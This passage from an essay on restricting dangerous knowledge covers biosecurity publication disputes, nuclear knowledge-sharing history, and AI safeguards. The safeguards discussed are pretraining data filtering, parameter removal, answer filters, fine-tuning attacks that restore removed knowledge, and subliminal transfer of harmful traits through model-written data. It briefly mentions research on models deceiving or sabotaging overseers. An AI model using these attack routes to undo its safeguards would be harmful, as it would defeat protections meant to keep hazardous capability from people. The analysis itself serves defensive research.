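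Erasmus went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. His lawyer claimed the rules' exemptions for information "in the public domain" and for "basic scientific research", but on 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both. It found that the paper went beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish it as a sign that it was new. It also held that the work had a practical goal, and that researchers can't decide for themselves whether their research counts as basic.

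In June 2015, by Enemark's account, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Erasmus no longer had a legal interest in the case because the government had given Fouchier his licence. The court didn't decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist who had read the judgments. In his view, the lower court's ruling had lost its force, but scientists generally assumed that they still had to apply for a licence. Anyone who wanted to challenge the requirement would have to sue before applying and delay publication during the case.

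The licence was also a poor fit for a written text. Van der Bruggen pointed out that publication in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although readers outside Europe might have the article within minutes. Under the EU rules, the government could also only grant or refuse the licence. It could not approve publication for selected readers only, which the Americans had wanted in December.

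### The Progressive and the problem of combined pieces

Some of the experts in Geneva said that the methods were not new, while the Haarlem judges said that the paper went beyond what was public. These statements seem to conflict, but both could be right if the paper's new contribution was to select known techniques and show what they achieved together. A court had faced a similar problem in 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*.

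*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified papers and worked from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret no matter who produces it. It argued that harmless public facts could become dangerous once someone collected and connected them. Judge Robert Warren barred publication in March 1979, mainly because he found that the article contained important ideas that were not public.

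The order lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had followed the case, wrote a long letter to a US senator containing much of the same information, and a newspaper in Madison printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its suit the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. As in the Dutch case, no appeal court ruled on the main question. By suing, the government had also confirmed to readers that Morland was close to the truth, which it would otherwise never have done.

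Enemark argues that publication gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, which readers would otherwise need time and skill to do themselves. He was answering Fouchier, who had argued that people with bad intentions didn't need his paper because similar methods were already in print. How much a published paper helps such people depends on what else they lack. Enemark cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that success in weapons programmes depends heavily on organisation and management, which a paper doesn't provide.

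The difficulty for a reviewer is that the danger of one item depends on what else is public. Let $P$ be everything already public and $T(P)$ the time an excluded group would need to get a working result from it. The cost of publishing an item $x$ is the time it saves that group:

$$\Delta(x)=T(P)-T(P\cup\{x\})$$

Suppose a training method for AI models has three parts, and a rival has three teams working in parallel, each of which would need four months to work out a different part. A paper that reveals one part doesn't save the rival any time, and neither does a second paper that reveals another, because the last part still takes four months. A third paper that reveals the last part saves the full four months, even though it reveals no more than either of the first two. A reviewer who considers each paper separately will readily approve the first two, and most of the method will be public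 by the time the third arrives.

The same arithmetic implies that the owner could preserve the whole four months by guarding one part well. But this works only if nobody can deduce that part from the others, and the Geneva experts believed specialists could do so with the bird flu papers.

The parts of an AI training method often come from different places. One laboratory might publish the mix of data it trained on, another might release code, and an engineer might mention the order of the training stages in a talk, so no single reviewer sees all three. A language model that can search and summarise papers also reduces the time and skill needed to put the parts together, which is one reason to filter such models' training data and outputs as well as what people publish.

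### Unworkable, or too late to be tested

One view is that redaction could not have worked in 2012, because the cuts hid too little from experts and there were too many legitimate readers, in too many countries, to keep the details secret. The other is that the attempt came too late to be a fair test. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that the danger was considered only after the scientists had submitted their papers. In March 2012 a member of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, complained that nobody assessed beforehand whether such research was desirable or dangerous to society.

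The official findings contain support for both. The Geneva group rejected redaction for these two papers but said a system for restricted access might be needed in future. Both the majority and the dissenters on the American board called for such a system. The board also said reviewers should identify dangerous research well before a manuscript is ready. A US policy issued that same month required regular review of certain federally funded research on dangerous germs and toxins.

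With more time in 2012, governments could have agreed on who would choose the readers and what those readers had to sign. But more time would not have made it possible to hide methods that specialists already knew. So the first verdict is stronger for the cuts, while giving a full text to selected readers remains largely untested.

If redaction is unworkable, a reviewer of an AI paper should decide between publishing it and withholding it entirely. The reviewer should mainly establish whether a competent team could rebuild the method from the result alone. The company that has halved the cost of training could test this by asking engineers who did not work on the project to rebuild the method from a draft that omits it. If they succeed within a few weeks, the cuts protect very little. The company would then have to review its announcements and conference talks as strictly as the paper, since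 the headline result may be enough to point a rival toward the method.

If the only problem with the attempt was that it came too late, the company should choose its readers and agree terms with them before there is anything to send. Review at the start of a project would not be enough. Van der Bruggen, who says Fouchier's team was surprised by its own result, wanted scientists to be able to consult a standing commission throughout their research. The Dutch government rejected that idea in October 2014. General principles are a weak substitute, because Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity and believed his work complied with it. An AI company could sensibly review a project again when an experiment gives an unexpectedly strong result and before anyone outside the project sees a draft.

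AI researchers often post papers online before any journal has seen them, so no editor can raise the alarm as the editors of *Science* did. A company can still stop a paper, because it employs the people who wrote it. It may also have far fewer readers to serve, like the company in the example, which has two partners, whereas the bird flu papers mattered to laboratories across the world. A university group has less control, since its students, co-authors and seminar audiences may know the method before anyone asks whether to restrict it.

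## Filtering what AI systems learn, say and pass on

A company that cuts a dangerous passage from its papers may still reveal it through a language model trained on it. To prevent this, the company can filter the training data, change the trained model or screen the model's answers. The choice matters most when outsiders get the model's weights, because they can retrain the model and run it without the company's software.

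| Where the company filters | How it works | What someone holding the weights can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Software scores each document, and the developer drops the risky ones before training | Little at first: they must find the missing material and teach it to the model, or put it in the prompt |
| Trained model, by suppression | Extra training makes the model refuse a subject or disrupts its handling of it | Most of it, often with a few hundred steps of further training |
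| Trained model, by removal | The developer confines a subject to certain parameters and sets them to zero | Little at first, as with filtered training data |
| Answers | A separate program checks requests and replies and blocks some of them | All of it, because the program is not part of the model file |

### Blocking answers

A filter on answers runs on the company's servers and checks every exchange, so the company can set it differently for each customer. It could apply a strict filter to the public and a looser one to a vaccine laboratory whose identity it has confirmed. Filtering the training data can't make that distinction, because everyone who uses the resulting model gets the same knowledge.

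Such a filter protects only the exchanges it covers. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The research group EleutherAI argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge after training can only work where people reach the model through interfaces that the developer monitors.

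Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, but fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) can reverse that change. The cheap removal of Llama 2's safety training, described earlier, used fine-tuning.

### Removing documents before training

A model that never learned a subject should be harder to misuse than one that learned it and then had it suppressed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using the full data for some models and filtered versions for others.

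The filter targeted biology that serves as a proxy for weapons knowledge without being very dangerous itself. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge of this biology with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by specialists. One sample question is about mutations seen when H5N1 spread through the air in a mammal, the subject of the bird flu papers.

The filter had two stages. In the first, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from specialist papers, and software flagged every document containing at least two of them. In the second, a small classifier trained on labelled examples decided which flagged documents to remove. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42 per cent of those in the main training phase. Even the two-stage filter added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

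| Model | Weapons-related biology, alternatives shown | Weapons-related biology, alternatives hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Keyword list, plus classifier in the final phase | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they couldn't see the alternative answers. They did better when they could, but this may be partly because they were good at multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, though the remaining choices may still have contained some clues.

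They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the specialist papers. The filtered models withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous subjects no longer produce their usual internal activity. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text removed this protection but had no such effect on the filtered models.

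The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so computing power would not stop anyone who could start it. O'Brien and colleagues think good material is harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering hinders amateurs much more than a state with its own specialists and papers.

Anthropic obtained a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on what was left. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on general tests. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 per cent reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25 per cent expected from guessing:

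$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

Two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing therefore remained. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42 to 50 per cent of that advantage when the model could see the answer options, and nearly all of it when the options were hidden. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differed. Chen and colleagues also left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

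Anyone who buys or builds a filter can be misled by how well it does in tests. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much computing power to run on the whole training set, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second check on documents that a lighter classifier had flagged. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model trained without any filter. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

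Outsiders can seldom check what companies do in practice. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of the open-weight model it released in 2025, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that the developers that mentioned such filtering gave no precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

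### Rare documents and imperfect filters

Even when a filter is right 95 per cent of the time, most of the text it removes can be harmless. If 10,000 of 1,000,000 documents are risky, a filter that catches 95 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will remove 9,500 risky documents and 49,500 harmless ones.

| | Documents | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
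| Harmless | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |

The filter removes 59,000 documents, of which 84 per cent are harmless. In general, if a share $p$ of the documents is risky, and the filter catches a share $r$ of the risky ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the harmless share of what it removes is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

The rarer the risky material, the closer this gets to 100 per cent.

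A second filter could check the 59,000 flagged documents. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two together would remove 2,475 harmless documents instead of 49,500, but they would leave 975 risky ones instead of 500. Real filters probably do less well, since they are likely to misclassify the same documents.

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list shows the same pattern. It caught 98 per cent of the risky documents in one test set, but 56 per cent of what it flagged was harmless, even though about 36 per cent of the set was risky. Risky material is much rarer in ordinary web text. The list alone removed 8.42 per cent of the main training documents, while the classifier removed 0.94 per cent when it had to be more confident before removing anything. If the true share of risky documents was close to 0.94 per cent, almost nine in ten of the documents the list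 removed were harmless.

The 500 remaining documents matter more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. If a model needs about 5,000 papers to become competent in some branch of virology, the filter has left it a tenth of what it needs. But if a single document can explain a useful trick in full, and 20 of the original documents do so, the chance that the filter catches all 20 is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent, so at least one will probably get through. A model may not retain something that appears only once in its training data, but one copy is enough if the model can find it with a search tool.

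The risky documents that filters miss are more worrying in larger training sets. At the same error rates, filtering 100 million documents would leave 50,000 risky ones. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite research which found that the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. They infer that larger models need more accurate filters for the same protection.

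### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues' own method tolerates some mislabelled documents. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and train the model as follows:

1. When a document carries the label "risky", training changes only the reserved parameters.
2. When a document is clearly safe, the developer switches the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
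3. All other documents, including risky ones that the labelling missed, train the whole network in the usual way.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

In the first step, the developer calculates the usual adjustment to every parameter, called the gradient, and discards the part that would change the rest of the network:

$$\nabla_\theta=\{\nabla_{\theta_{\text{reserved}}},\,0\}$$

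Once the reserved part starts to specialise, unlabelled documents on the same subject mostly change that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left the label off 20 per cent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After they removed the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. If a data filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

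They also trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any level of general performance, the method removed more of this knowledge than data filtering did, though it slowed general learning by about 6 per cent. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as after strict data filtering. A model treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training, needed only 13 million.

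Shilov and colleagues measured how well these models predicted text about biology, not whether they could help anyone do something dangerous. Leakage from unlabelled documents shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but even the largest was tiny compared with current commercial models.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to a "mixture of experts", a network in which a router picks a few of many smaller parts, called experts, to process each token. Hazardous text trains only designated experts, and general text never uses them. The method is meant to make hazardous knowledge fade from the original experts. The developer can then remove the designated ones.

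This method is attractive for selective sharing because a single training run produces two models. Shilov and colleagues suggest that trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers, could have the full version while everyone else gets the one without the reserved parameters. Nobody can recover those parameters from the public file, because it no longer contains them. But a partner that received the full weights could copy them, so the company would be safer offering the full version through an API.

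### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without its summary in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the summary, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the summary. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness.

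O'Brien and colleagues think this adds little danger when a model has to search for the text, since a person could run the same search. That argument is weaker when the person can't understand the paper without help or needs to combine several papers.

They also see a use for the weakness. A company could give everyone the same filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only for trusted users. It could then withdraw access to the library without retraining the model. This works only while the company runs the model, because someone with the weights could supply the papers themselves.

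### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these data and answer filters look for text about a risky subject. But developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and such text can pass on a trait without mentioning it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

Researchers gave a "teacher" copy of GPT-4.1 a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" copy on the lists, which contained nothing about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*. Students trained on number lists from a teacher with harmful tendencies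 encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model.

A few positions in the text seem to explain part of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues on the rare points where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. An ordinary reader sees only one arbitrary number in place of another at these points, but hiding them from the student mostly stopped the transfer.

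Later experiments transferred capability-relevant skills, not just preferences such as a taste for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a task no model could have encountered before. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday requests, and the researchers removed all digits and any words connected with the task. The predictions of a student model trained on the filtered text explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula.

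The student learned the new skill only when it was given the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens. A student trained on the text alone explained none of the variation. A company can therefore prevent this transfer by giving customers only the text. However, text alone did strengthen a skill the student already had in weak form. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

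Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the instructions given to the model differed between training and testing. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for their student models, so their results don't rule out this explanation. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight further tasks, even after keyword rules and an AI judge had filtered the data. It also proposes a way to detect and prevent the transfer.

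Models may not always need to share a base model for a trait to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between the models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary language carried a trait between models of different designs, while lists of numbers did not.

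So developers cannot show that machine-written data is safe to pass on just by checking its meaning. They also need to know which model wrote it and which model will train on it. The full and reduced versions from Shilov and colleagues' method share a base. If a company used the full version to write training examples for the reduced one, those examples might restore some of the missing ability even if they looked harmless. This is an inference, since the experiments above did not try to transfer dangerous biology. The company could guard against it by using the reduced version as the teacher, or by testing the student again after training. A rival with a different base model would probably gain little in this way, although it could still learn from the content of the answers through ordinary distillation.

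### From biology to knowledge about building AI

The filtering experiments removed knowledge of biology, weapons and Spanish. We can only infer how well the same methods would remove knowledge about building AI.

Filtering is probably easier for biology than for AI research, because biology's vocabulary is more distinctive. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term on their list only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in the risky papers, and the names of viruses and laboratory techniques often meet that standard. A description of a better way to train a language model uses words such as "gradient", "matrix" and "batch", which are common in mathematics textbooks and ordinary program code. If the filter in the worked example therefore flagged 20 per cent of harmless documents instead of 5 per cent, it would remove 198,000 of them, and they would make up 95 per cent of everything it removed.

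Filtering out AI research would also hurt a model's performance in more valuable subjects. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. The subjects closest to AI research are mathematics and programming, which many customers want a model for. A developer might accept a model that is weak in virology, but is unlikely to accept one that can't write software.

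A model that keeps its mathematics and programming could work out some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts found in a few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness, which it has failed to prevent reliably. By that reasoning, filtering might keep a model from knowing the exact proportions of a data recipe, but it would do much less to stop the model from finding faults in training code, which draws on general programming skill.

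Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. They have not tested the idea. They intend it to make models behave better, not to keep methods from rivals.

A company's own secrets are easier to filter in one respect, because the company knows where it keeps them. The company that halved its training costs can exclude the folders containing its method from the training data of any model that outsiders will use, without needing a classifier to recognise the idea. But if its engineers use an AI assistant to work on the method, they put the secret code into the assistant's prompts, so the company also has to keep the records of those conversations out of later training data.

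## Choosing recipients: nuclear knowledge among allies and rivals

Some recipients will need knowledge that its owner would rather withhold, however well the owner filters what it shares, so the owner has to decide which of them to trust. Governments have made this decision about nuclear weapons since 1943. The United States shared its knowledge with Britain, stopped, and started again. It secretly coached France, told the Soviet Union about a safety device, and later withheld the details of such devices from Pakistan.

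A government that wants a bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material and a design that makes the material explode. The material is either plutonium, which is made in a reactor, or uranium enriched in its rarer form. Producing it requires large, expensive plants, whereas a smaller number of specialists can work out the design.

### Britain, cut off and readmitted

The Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in August 1943, restricted sharing by content as well as by recipient. Scientists from the two countries working on the same research problem could exchange everything. The two governments would share information about the design and running of large plants only if it helped to finish the bomb sooner. About two dozen scientists from Britain therefore worked on the weapon at Los Alamos, the American laboratory in New Mexico, but the British learned much less about the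 reactors that made its plutonium. Each government also promised not to tell third parties anything about the project without the other's consent.

In August 1946 a new Atomic Energy Act barred Americans from giving weapons information to any foreign country, including Britain. Most members of Congress didn't know about the secret agreement. Brien McMahon, the senator who had sponsored the Act, reportedly told Churchill years later that he would not have pushed it through if he had seen the agreement.

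Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. It is hard to say how much of that time was due to the American cut-off. William Penney, who led the design work, had been at Los Alamos, and his device resembled the Nagasaki bomb. The slow part was building reactors and a plant to extract the plutonium, and Britain did not have enough for a test until 1952. American drawings would have shortened that work, but Britain would still have had to build the plants.

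The cut-off forced Britain to use more money and scientists when it was short of both, and it may have made British reactors less safe. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale caught fire while its operators were releasing energy that had built up in the graphite core. American engineers had longer experience with graphite reactors, so British engineers had good reason to want their advice, though nobody can show that it would have prevented the fire.

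The United States also made concessions, because it still needed things that Britain controlled. In January 1948 it agreed to exchange information in nine limited areas. In return it received a larger share of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, and Britain gave up its right to be consulted before an American nuclear attack.

The United States and Britain resumed full exchange in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress amended the Act to let the government share weapon designs with an ally that had made substantial progress on its own. Such a rule limits what the owner gives away, because the recipient has already solved most of the problem. In 1958 only Britain qualified, and it soon based one of its warheads on an American design.

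However, the rule rewards allies for building a bomb first. Officials also worried about the effect on countries that had not started building one. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) quotes a letter in which President Kennedy warned the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that helping France would make the Germans more likely to want nuclear weapons eventually. An owner that shares knowledge with one ally has to expect requests from the others.

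### France and the yes-or-no answer

France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960, and the United States refused to help it build better ones. President Nixon secretly reversed that policy. The public learned of this in 1989 from an article in *Foreign Policy* by Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist who had interviewed more than 100 former officials. Ullman claimed that the Americans used a practice called negative guidance, in which French designers described what they were doing or planning and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track, without having to hand over documents.

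A yes-or-no answer can be worth a great deal to someone who already has a short list of ideas. If the listener thinks that "yes" has probability $p$, the average information in the answer, measured in bits, is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This reaches its maximum of one bit when $p$ is one half. Suppose a team has eight equally promising designs, only one of which works, and needs six months to build and test each. If it tries them in random order, it will build 4.5 designs on average, which takes 27 months. If an expert first answers three questions that each halve the list, such as "Is it one of these four?", the team can build the right design first and save 21 months on average.

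Answers about a single design usually convey less. With eight candidates, asking "Is it this one?" yields only about 0.54 bits, and a "no" cuts the expected time from 27 months to 24. But with only two candidates, telling the team that one is wrong identifies the other as right. The French wanted something close to this. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a collection of declassified documents with a commentary, the French defence minister Robert Galley argued in August 1973 that "choosing between two ways of triggering" a warhead did not require approval from Congress. If an adviser may only say "wrong", the listener can also take silence to mean "right".

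The method appealed to Washington for several reasons. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, believed the United States could criticise French ideas without the consent of Congress, apparently because the law regulated the direct transfer of information. He could also decide how fast the French learned. Kissinger wanted to use the aid to steer French policy in Europe, and he told colleagues that he meant to make Galley "drool" before giving him anything. An adviser also learns how far a team has come, because the team has to describe its work to get an answer.

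The documents support only part of Ullman's account. They show Galley asking for negative guidance in the summer of 1973 and Kissinger discussing it in much the same terms. A declassified American paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive lists it among the forms of help that a small team "will" provide, but this plan does not prove that the help was given. At the end of 1974 a Pentagon official called the new topics "essentially dormant". President Giscard d'Estaing raised the matter in August 1975, telling Kissinger and President Ford that it would help "if you could tell more to our people negatively". The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975) records an American official telling the French that November that nobody had authorised help with the trigger, because it conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act.

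If Americans did give such answers, they probably did so later. Ullman thought the collaboration was most intense under President Carter, who took office in 1977. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais treats the practice as established in *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, published by WMD Junction, and notes that Giscard mentioned it in his memoirs in 1991. He adds that, as far as the public knows, Washington never gave France a warhead design or anything else France could not have developed alone. French archives on the subject are closed. The request and the idea are well documented, but the evidence for the answers comes from the memories of people who took part.

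The American and French governments both confirmed the wider cooperation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, Ullman thought it had "almost certainly" broken American law. The White House and the State Department replied that it had been entirely consistent with the Atomic Energy Act. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that the French defence ministry denied that its forces depended on foreign technology.

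An earlier episode is better evidence that a short answer can speed up a weapons programme. Billaud, a French weapons scientist, recounts how a tip from a foreign source hastened France's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1968. The source was reportedly William Cook, a British weapons scientist, who confirmed that an idea the French team already had, but had not prioritised over others, was the right one.

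Documents on the French missile programme show how limits on sharing can loosen over time. In 1971 Nixon approved "minimal" aid, under which Americans would help France make its existing missiles more reliable but would not help it develop new ones. French engineers sent summaries of their technical problems, and the Americans replied with advice. The Pentagon refused to share a star-tracking navigation system because it would have made French missiles accurate enough to hit an enemy's weapons. The French said the advice saved them "time and money", and within about a year they were asking for help with smaller warheads and the next generation of missiles. The White House agreed to share more in 1973 and 1975.

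Even a well-drawn limit on sharing depends on the scientists who meet to keep to it. Ullman's interviewees told him they had no confidence that anyone really knew what American scientists had said to their French colleagues "over lunch and dinner". Officials can check a document before it is sent, but they would have to be present to check a conversation.

### A lock for rivals

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. The first ones were little more than combination locks in the firing system. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, which a rogue officer or a host country's troops might have seized.

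The United States also stood to gain if Soviet weapons had locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. A lock does not make an explosion larger, so this kind of knowledge is among the safest to give a rival. It still carries some risk because a government that trusts its locks may feel able to spread its weapons more widely or keep them readier to fire.

Accounts differ on what the Soviet Union received. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs" in the early 1960s. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has studied the transfer of nuclear safety technology, says it shared only the general concept. The best-known disclosure fits Ding's description. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan, by most accounts intending the Soviet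 government to take notice. Such a speech could explain what a lock was for and that the Americans found it practical, but an engineer could not have built a particular lock from it. It is therefore safer to say that the United States disclosed the idea than that it handed over designs.

American officials later made the same distinction with France. Their November 1971 guidance for safety talks allowed them to explain the principles of the locks but not the details, although another document suggests that they planned to share some details. The idea was probably enough for the Soviet Union, which had many weapon engineers and could build a lock to suit its own weapons.

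Pakistan was a harder case after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American officials feared that extremists might seize one of its weapons. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal, including on training and detection equipment, but had decided not to share the locks themselves.

By then the general concept was public, so only the details were worth asking for. Designers had moved the locks deeper into the weapon, and some later versions encrypt the information a warhead needs to fire. Explaining such a lock in useful detail could reveal how the warhead works. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also an obstacle, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear weapons state and its parties have promised not to help such countries make bombs. The Pakistanis, for their part, suspected that an American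 lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons.

Both sides have a reason to prefer sharing general ideas over finished devices. The owner reveals less, and the recipient doesn't have to trust hardware it cannot fully inspect, which could contain a hidden switch. But a recipient that gets only the idea needs the skill to turn it into a device.

Trust built beforehand can make more detailed exchanges possible. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws this lesson from the locks, arguing that earlier contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) recalls such contact between American and Chinese scientists, whose cooperation on nuclear science, power and civil safety began soon after the political opening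 between the two countries in the early 1970s. But the disclosure to the Soviets came only weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, so sharing a simple idea needs much less goodwill than sharing a piece of equipment.

### Trusted insiders: Khan and Fuchs

In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty to develop gas centrifuges through a consortium called Urenco. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, which pushes the heavier form outwards. The three governments chose one another carefully and agreed on rules for secrecy.

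Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got access to the designs by working for a subcontractor of the Dutch partner, an engineering firm in Amsterdam that he joined in 1972. In 1974 he spent time at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, taking centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned.

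Besides the drawings, Khan had spent more than three years among centrifuge engineers and knew which European firms to buy from. Even with that help and a large budget, Pakistan did not produce uranium enriched enough for a bomb until the early or middle 1980s. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

Khan's network then sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it surrendered thousands of centrifuge parts and plans for a warhead, some of them with Chinese text. China had reportedly given Pakistan the warhead design two decades earlier. Libya had bought roughly what Pakistan had, but it lacked the engineers to make the parts work together and had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges.

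Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain and become a British subject, came to Los Alamos in 1944 as a member of the British team. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, relied on British assurances that the team's members could be trusted. In June 1945, a month before the first test, Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy of it on 29 August 1949.

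In both cases the owner chose a sound partner and let that partner choose the people involved. The Dutch government never meant to share centrifuges with Pakistan, and Britain did not want to inform Moscow. Each additional partner brings employees and contractors whom the owner did not select and may never meet. Fuchs's confession in January 1950 also damaged the partnership between Britain and the United States, whose talks on closer cooperation then collapsed.

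The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so the spies probably saved it two or three years. They could not save more because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors. Soviet scientists already had a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but their leaders chose to copy the American bomb first because they knew it worked. So part of what Fuchs gave them, like the tip to the French hydrogen bomb team, showed capable people which of their options was certain to succeed.

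### Why blueprints were not enough

Libya's failure fits the argument MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue from the history of weapons programmes and from designers' recollections that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice, as well as written instructions. They also argue that nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, be uninvented if designers stopped working and trained no successors. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would then have to do something like reinvent them, and could not simply copy earlier designers' written records.

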